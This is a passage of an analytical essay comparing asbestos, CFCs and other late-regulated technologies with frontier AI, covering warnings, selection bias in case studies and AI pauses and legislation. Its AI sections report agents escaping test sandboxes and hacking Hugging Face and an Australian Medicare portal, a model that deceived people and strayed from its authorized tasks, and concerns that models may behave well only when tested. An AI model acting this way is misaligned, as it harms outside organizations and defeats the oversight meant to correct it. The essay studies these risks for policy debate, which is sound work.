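Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Companies began mining it on a large scale in the 1870s, first to insulate boilers and ships and later for use in roofing, cement and brakes. People who breathe in the fibres may develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. They may also develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades after exposure.

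The first warnings about asbestos came from officials. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers. A government doctor had looked at it under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like fragments. In 1906 the French inspector Denis Auribault described about 50 deaths at an asbestos textile factory in Normandy. That year a London doctor told a British government committee about a patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom.

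Strong evidence came in 1930, when two more British inspectors, Merewether and Price, published a study of 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had scarred lungs, including most of those who had done the work for 20 years or more. In 1931, 33 years after Deane's report, the government set rules for controlling dust in asbestos factories. The rules did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who used the finished products, and many of them later died of asbestos-related diseases.

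American companies knew about asbestosis and tried to keep it quiet. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, another asbestos company: "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The lawyer agreed. A group of companies also paid for animal experiments on the condition that they could approve anything the researchers published. In 1943 the scientist in charge, Leroy Gardner, found tumours in 9 of 11 mice that had breathed asbestos. He thought the result needed testing in a better experiment. He died in 1946, and the companies had the tumours left out of the report published in 1951.

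Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist, published much better evidence in 1955. Men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of an asbestos factory in Rochdale were about ten times as likely as other men to die of lung cancer. The factory's owners had tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked mesothelioma to asbestos, including in people who had lived near the mines but never worked in them.

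Most of the asbestos ever used was mined after evidence of its dangers had begun to emerge. World production rose about 14-fold, from about 340,000 tonnes in 1930 to about 4.8 million in 1977. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. Because the diseases take so long to develop, many of today's victims inhaled the fibres decades ago.

About 70 countries have banned all or nearly all uses of asbestos, including the whole European Union since 2005. The United States tried in 1989, but a court threw out most of the ban two years later. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported, and gave some users up to 12 years to stop. Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine asbestos, and India imports large quantities, mainly for cement roofing.

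After 1930, anyone who read government reports could learn of the danger of asbestosis, but many workers did not read them. The harm was concealed from those workers, while officials knew of it and accepted most of it for decades. The evidence of bad motives is stronger for asbestos than for leaded petrol because the letters survive.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to invent CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people if they leaked. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley showed that the new gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

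Nobody suspected CFCs of any harm for more than 40 years. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding them in the air throughout a voyage from Britain to Antarctica, and wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard." The next year two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what would happen to the gases.

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light knocks off a chlorine atom, which reacts with ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

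- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can begin again. A single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before something else removes it.

The manufacturers replied that this was only a theory, and in 1974 nobody had measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they were dangerous. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, based on the theory and laboratory work. A few other countries did the same. But companies kept finding other uses for CFCs, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its earlier peak.

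In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. Nobody, including Molina and Rowland, had predicted such a large loss. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production by the end of the century. That same month, scientists flying over Antarctica found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, where the ozone was disappearing. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

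The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to cooperate by restricting trade with those that refused to join and having richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali agreed a $695 million budget for the fund for the next three years, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Members have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Cheating is hard to hide because anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

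CFCs were easier to ban partly because few companies made them and the largest expected to sell the replacements. A miner or roofer who relied on asbestos also had more to lose from an asbestos ban than most buyers of aerosol deodorant had to lose from a CFC ban.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. If countries keep their current policies, it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

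The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and notes that it contained more ozone than the worst holes of the early 2000s. A loophole in the treaty may matter more. Companies can still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) estimates that about 3.6% leaks, which could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

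It is hard to say how many people CFCs have harmed, because skin cancer takes decades to develop and also depends on how much time people spend in the sun. The EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

### How much people knew

The table adds the bison and two of the harms from fracking. "Limit" means the first lasting and binding limit, even if it covered only part of the problem.

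| Harm | Spread began | Credible warning | Strong evidence | Limit | State of knowledge during the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the bison | 1871 | 1872 | Mid-1870s | Mid-1890s | Known and accepted |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 | 1972 | Suspected but disputed, later known and accepted |
| Asbestos | 1870s | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | Suspected, then known but partly concealed |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1987 | 1978 | Unknown until 1974, then disputed |
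| Fracking: earthquakes | 2000s | 1960s | 1960s | 2016 | Known and accepted |
| Fracking: low birth weight | 2000s | About 2008 | 2017 | 2014 (New York) | Suspected, with little research |

People had warned of all three harms before governments acted. The warning about CFCs came late, after four decades of spreading use, but governments first limited them only four years later. The first limits took about 33 years after the first warning for asbestos and 50 for leaded petrol. In these cases, slow responses to warnings did more damage than late warnings.

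This counts against a simple version of the foresight reading, though people did not fully understand the harms. Clark suspected in 1922 that lead was harmful but could not have said how many IQ points people would lose, and Deane knew nothing about mesothelioma. Officials had to decide whether a suspicion was strong enough to act on, and they usually waited for proof.

The table is also biased, because it can't include harms that nobody has discovered yet. If a common product is damaging people's health today without anyone knowing, it belongs in the "unknown" category but is missing from the table. The table therefore shows that people often ignored warnings, but it doesn't show that there is always a warning.

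The dates also complicate the claim that people stop only when a limit is forced on them. Most of the limits followed the damage. But the United States banned CFC spray cans before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, although some loss had probably already happened. The Montreal Protocol came after the discovery of the ozone hole but before scientists had established its cause.

### Choosing cases because they ended badly

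People remember leaded petrol and asbestos because they turned out so badly. Choosing cases by their outcome hides how often similar cases turn out well.

Suppose a historian writes a book about 20 technologies that each caused a disaster. If companies introduced 40 comparable technologies in the same period, half ended in disaster, and anyone would be right to worry about the next one. If companies introduced 4,000, only one in 200 did. The book could be the same in either case, so readers could not work out the disaster rate from it, even if the historian added a 21st disaster.

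The same problem affects early warnings. Suppose people warned about 18 of the 20 disasters and about a tenth of the technologies that proved harmless.

| | 40 technologies | 4,000 technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 20 | 20 |
| Share that ended in disaster | 50% | 0.5% |
| Warnings that proved right | 18 | 18 |
| Warnings that proved wrong | 2 | 398 |
| Share of warnings that proved right | 90% | 4% |

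In both columns, someone who studied only the disasters would find that 90% of them followed a neglected warning. But in the second column, a government that acted on every warning would be wrong 24 times out of 25. That might still be worthwhile if acting had few downsides or a disaster was irreversible.

Hand-picked cases are still useful. The letters between asbestos companies are enough on their own to show how a company can hide a harm, and one counterexample can refute the claim that people never hold back. Hand-picked cases also support the first premise of the distrust argument, that powerful technologies have repeatedly spread before people understood their risks, because that premise needs only several examples. But the conclusion that we should expect the next technology to go the same way depends on how often new technologies go wrong, which no number of hand-picked cases can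 show.

### The "Late Lessons" reports and the search for false alarms

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes. The first, from 2001, has chapters on asbestos, CFCs and a dozen other subjects. According to its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came in each case and what regulators then did. The second volume, from 2013, added leaded petrol, among other subjects.

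Almost all the cases in both volumes are "false negatives," meaning that somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it. The finding that warnings came early is therefore partly a result of how the authors chose the cases, since a harm that nobody foresaw would not have fitted the title.

The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for cases in which a government took precautions against something that turned out to be harmless, but received no suitable examples. The agency later acknowledged this gap, and Hansen and Tickner tried to fill it in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. Most came from a few books by opponents of heavy regulation.

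They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence," that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met these criteria. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, which critics had dismissed but which damaged some mountain forests. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. The rest failed for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted.

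The largest of the four real false alarms began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new type of swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country, at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and some people died from side effects. The other three false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans; American limits on irradiating food to kill germs; and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected.

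Hansen and Tickner argue that most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. Nobody in 1976 could have known that the flu would not return, and millions might have died if it had. This defence is fair, but it also applies to inventions that proved harmful. A chemist in 1930 had good reason to think that CFCs were safer than the gases they replaced, and deserves some credit for that if people deserve credit for sensible precautions that proved unnecessary.

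The strict definition explains much of the low count, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on all of them, the count would rise from 4 to about 33.

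The definition also leaves out harmful mistakes by people other than regulators. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. They also exclude nuclear power, partly because high costs and radioactive waste gave people other reasons to stop building reactors. They do not weigh those reasons against the deaths from coal smoke that more reactors would have prevented.

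In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to how Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had judged the cases in an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He argued that they called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real.

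Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that few of the 88 are real false alarms. Cox's criticism makes the true number uncertain but does not show that it is large. Even a perfect count would not show how often precaution is mistaken, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints. Calculating that rate requires the total number of precautions governments have taken, including those that nobody complained about. Maas's point about technologies that nobody deployed also applies, since people may never learn that a product was safe if a government banned it early.

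### Better samples

One way to avoid hand-picking cases is to choose them at random. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, did this to find out which of the two was more cautious. Earlier researchers had studied a few prominent subjects, such as genetically modified food, and reached conflicting conclusions. Hammitt and colleagues collected almost 12,000 descriptions of risks from published lists and reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 of these at random and scored how strictly each side had regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference between the two on average.

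Their method took about two years of work and still depended on risks that somebody had recorded. It also measured how strict the rules were, not whether the dangers were real. The distrust argument would need a similar random sample of new technologies that tracked how each one turned out, and nobody seems to have done this.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer by starting from warnings instead of disasters. He took an earlier researcher's list of 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971 and judged them with a generation of hindsight. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings (58%) proved valid and 13 did not. That rate is far from either column of the made-up example, though with only 31 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. The sample also leaves out warnings that never became a public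 controversy, such as Deane's in 1898.

Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were right more often than warnings from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage made no difference. Molina and Rowland's paper fits this pattern well, but the first warnings about asbestos do not, because they came from government inspectors who had visited the factories.

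## Whether AI is being deployed before its risks are understood

The makers of leaded petrol and asbestos denied or hid the danger of what they sold. Some of the companies that build frontier AI publish long reports on how their models might cause a catastrophe, and their leaders have begun to ask governments for limits, but these companies also keep building stronger models. Comparing AI with the earlier cases means asking what the developers know, who is warning them, who bears the harm when something goes wrong, and what has made anyone stop.

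### What the developers know

AI companies assess the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that this would lead to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible." In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to low, though it thought the evidence might still support very low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists reasons the new rating could be too optimistic. Models might be better at acting in secret than the company believes, and their abilities might jump suddenly as they grow. They might also notice more often than Anthropic thinks that they are being tested, which would allow a model that behaved well only during tests to pass them all.

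METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, checked this part of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

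This was a fairly light review. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. About two weeks later METR published a second review, with access to much more of the company's private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning.

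A low risk rating based on what a model can't yet do holds only until the next model. A lasting rating would require a reliable way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, which nobody has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science "nascent." She writes that companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

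OpenAI holds a similar view of its own methods. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write "safety cases," structured arguments, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But it treats full safety cases as a future goal, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

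The danger of losing control of AI is suspected but disputed, as the danger of leaded petrol was in the 1920s. As then, much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the product. But outsiders can now see some of the companies' data and publish their doubts within months, whereas Robert Kehoe's account of lead went largely unchallenged for four decades.

### Incidents that came out afterwards

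Some harms are now documented. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

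The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that staff had reduced the safeguards on its models to test their full ability to attack computer systems. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

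This happened during a test, before OpenAI had put the models on sale. Small trials are the usual response to the Collingridge dilemma, but a trial of a capable agent can itself cause harm. A company can therefore harm outsiders even if it is careful about what it releases.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." Australian patients, like people living beside a gas well, had no say in whether to take the risk.

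A three-month gap can mean that a company kept quiet or that it didn't notice. A legal duty to report incidents would help in the first case, but only better monitoring would help in the second.

The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. If OpenAI's agents had carried out ten million tasks, the 19 published cases would be about one in 500,000. If monitors had caught only a tenth of the real cases, the rate would be about one in 50,000. A company that looked less carefully, or published less, would have fewer published cases. The published cases therefore establish that agents break out of their limits, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens or which company is safest.

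### Warnings from inside the companies

The first warnings about asbestos came from factory inspectors, and the first about CFCs came from university chemists. Many of the warnings about AI come from people who build it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

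Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). In internal tests, staff had found these models, which were far more powerful than the public ones, hard to contain or control. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold models back.

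These employees have better information than almost anyone else, but outsiders cannot check it, and "many" could mean a small minority of the staff. People who think AI is unusually dangerous may also be more likely to join companies that talk about the danger. Even so, unlike the people who warned about leaded petrol, these employees would lose money if governments listened to them.

Speaking up can still be risky. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That belief does not establish OpenAI's reasons.

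### Pauses and a shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened the security of its research systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company then resumed some smaller training runs but kept the largest planned run on hold.

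OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required extra safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reached a "Critical" level of dangerous ability. The slowdown was therefore partly the result of a rule that OpenAI had set 16 months earlier.

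The rule leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgment, however. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends them. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

A second pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes precautions that are sensible but were introduced after its models had already got out. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff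 must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more than earlier models did and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI acted without waiting for the public to be harmed. It gave up sales of one model only briefly, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

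All of these pauses were shorter than the biologists' seven-month pause before and during Asilomar. They may also have required less sacrifice than they appear to. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

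### Why the builders ask for limits

By September Dario Amodei had abandoned his January view that slowing AI substantially was untenable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and that commercial competition was making the risks worse.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much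 stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable," because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and expects great benefits from the technology.

OpenAI has made similar requests. OpenAI supports international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this slows its own models.

If these requests are sincere, they fit the coordination reading of the distrust argument. The fishermen in Gordon's model would want a limit on boats for the same reason. But nobody knows whether the companies would accept a binding rule, because no government has yet imposed one like Amodei's.

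David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable, because if audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of its revenue on them, but a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the few companies that train the largest models.

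A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October further supports the charge. The company said the bill would require tests, published findings, independent evaluation and strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might even make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The November plan is harder to explain by self-interest. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it would let states pass stricter laws, and complying with it would not protect a company from being sued.

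One can also accept that Amodei is sincere and still not want him to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November. Mowshowitz adds that a company trying to set a good example while in the lead also makes its rivals speed up.

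What Anthropic has done alone is modest. It will try out a 14-day waiting period, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what such waits would achieve if companies kept to them throughout:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
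|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to a single run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. All these figures are very uncertain, since they come from a forecast of something that has never happened. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate that agreement.

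### The state of the law

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The United States still has no federal law that limits frontier AI. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

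Members of Congress have gone further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that were on the table on 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would do:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main differences |
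|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

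None of the three would override stronger state laws. As recently as June, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a strong law more likely, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

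Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. If that is right, those measures would start too late to affect this development. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the 18-month delay matters much less.

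California already has a law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not let the state stop a model. The act is based on a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, described in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

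The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. But the EU's AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers argue that this puts tests on unreleased models, the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened, beyond the Commission's reach.

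### Who can lift the limits

Most of the companies' pauses followed an incident, but whether they came too late depends on which harm is meant. OpenAI stopped training after agents had broken into other organizations' computers. But nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in a way that endangered civilization, so all the limits came before that harm, just as the United States banned CFC spray cans before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. A small accident can be a useful warning of a larger one if people act on it. Texas had such a warning from Oklahoma's earthquakes and still let companies inject more wastewater.

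The limits also differ in who could remove them:

| Limit | What prompted it | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | An incident and a threshold set in 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's access to the internet | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests before release | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Fear that AI will soon improve itself too fast | Anthropic |
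| EU enforcement powers | A law adopted in 2024 | EU lawmakers |

The EU's law is the clearest example of a legislature setting a limit before the damage, since it predates the incidents by two years. The other limits depend on the companies continuing to want them.

Anthropic has already withdrawn one such limit. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The decision can be defended if Amodei was right in January that rivals would go ahead anyway. But the original promise was the kind of limit that, according to the distrust argument, people never choose, and Anthropic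 could abandon it because nobody else could enforce it. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

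## How far the historical cases apply to AI

Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause looks a little like the US government's unenforced treaties with the Plains nations, because in both cases someone agreed to a limit in advance and later let it lapse. But it would be rash to conclude that frontier AI will end as the bison hunt did, since two situations can share many features that did not affect how the first one turned out.

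### When a likeness supports a conclusion

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they share something else. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has ever found an acceptable general rule for such arguments.

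Counting the similarities between two cases does not show how well one applies to the other. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so this added similarity is a reason to expect less life on Mars now than there was then.

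The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that similarities between two cases support an argument by analogy only if they are causally connected to the outcome in the earlier case. The argument also fails if the new case lacks something essential to that connection, which the philosopher Paul Bartha calls a "critical disanalogy." Hesse's rule is slightly too strict, because a strong correlation can sometimes stand in for a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause that linked this property to the other 12. The distrust argument has to identify causes because it has no such correlation to rely on. Its cases are a handful of disasters that people remember because they were disasters.

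Taylor attributes the slaughter of the bison to three conditions: a cheap tanning method, open access, and a price that hardly fell however many hides the hunters sold. AI has also become valuable very quickly. But access is less open, because building a frontier model takes far more than the rifle and wagon a hunter needed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) also reports that prices for services such as translation and drafting are already collapsing. AI may still be dangerous, but the slaughter of the bison is weak evidence of it, because two of Taylor's three conditions are doubtful for AI.

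Writers often don't say which part of a historical case they are relying on. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object to loose comparisons of AI with the printing press for this reason. They separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. The press could not work without producing thousands of identical copies, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because translators put religious texts into everyday languages and local princes protected the rebels.

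The same distinction applies to the bison. Every hide became valuable as a structural consequence of the new tanning method, but open access was contingent on officials choosing not to enforce the treaties. A campaigner who expects similar open access with AI has to argue that today's officials will make a similar choice. Qadri and colleagues admit that people can dispute what counts as structural. For example, AI models may be hard to understand because of how training works, which would be structural, or because companies have spent too little on studying them, which would be contingent.

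### Comparing AI with the earlier cases

The table compares AI with the earlier cases on the features that affected how those cases turned out.

| Feature | Earlier cases | Frontier AI | Effect on the distrust argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Thousands of bison hunters, but only a few makers of CFCs | A few developers, very many users | Weaker, if somebody can bind the developers |
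| A resource that runs out | The bison | None, though chips, power and data can be scarce | Stronger |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people with no say | People with no say and, in a catastrophe, the developers too | Slightly weaker |
| Speed of spread | About a decade for the hide trade, many decades for asbestos | Hundreds of millions of users in a year or two | Stronger |
| Whether people can reverse the damage | Partly, over decades | Possibly not at all | Stronger |
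| Whether the technology acts by itself | No | Some agents already have | Stronger |
| Early warnings | Often ignored, and late for CFCs | Public, and partly from the developers | Weaker |

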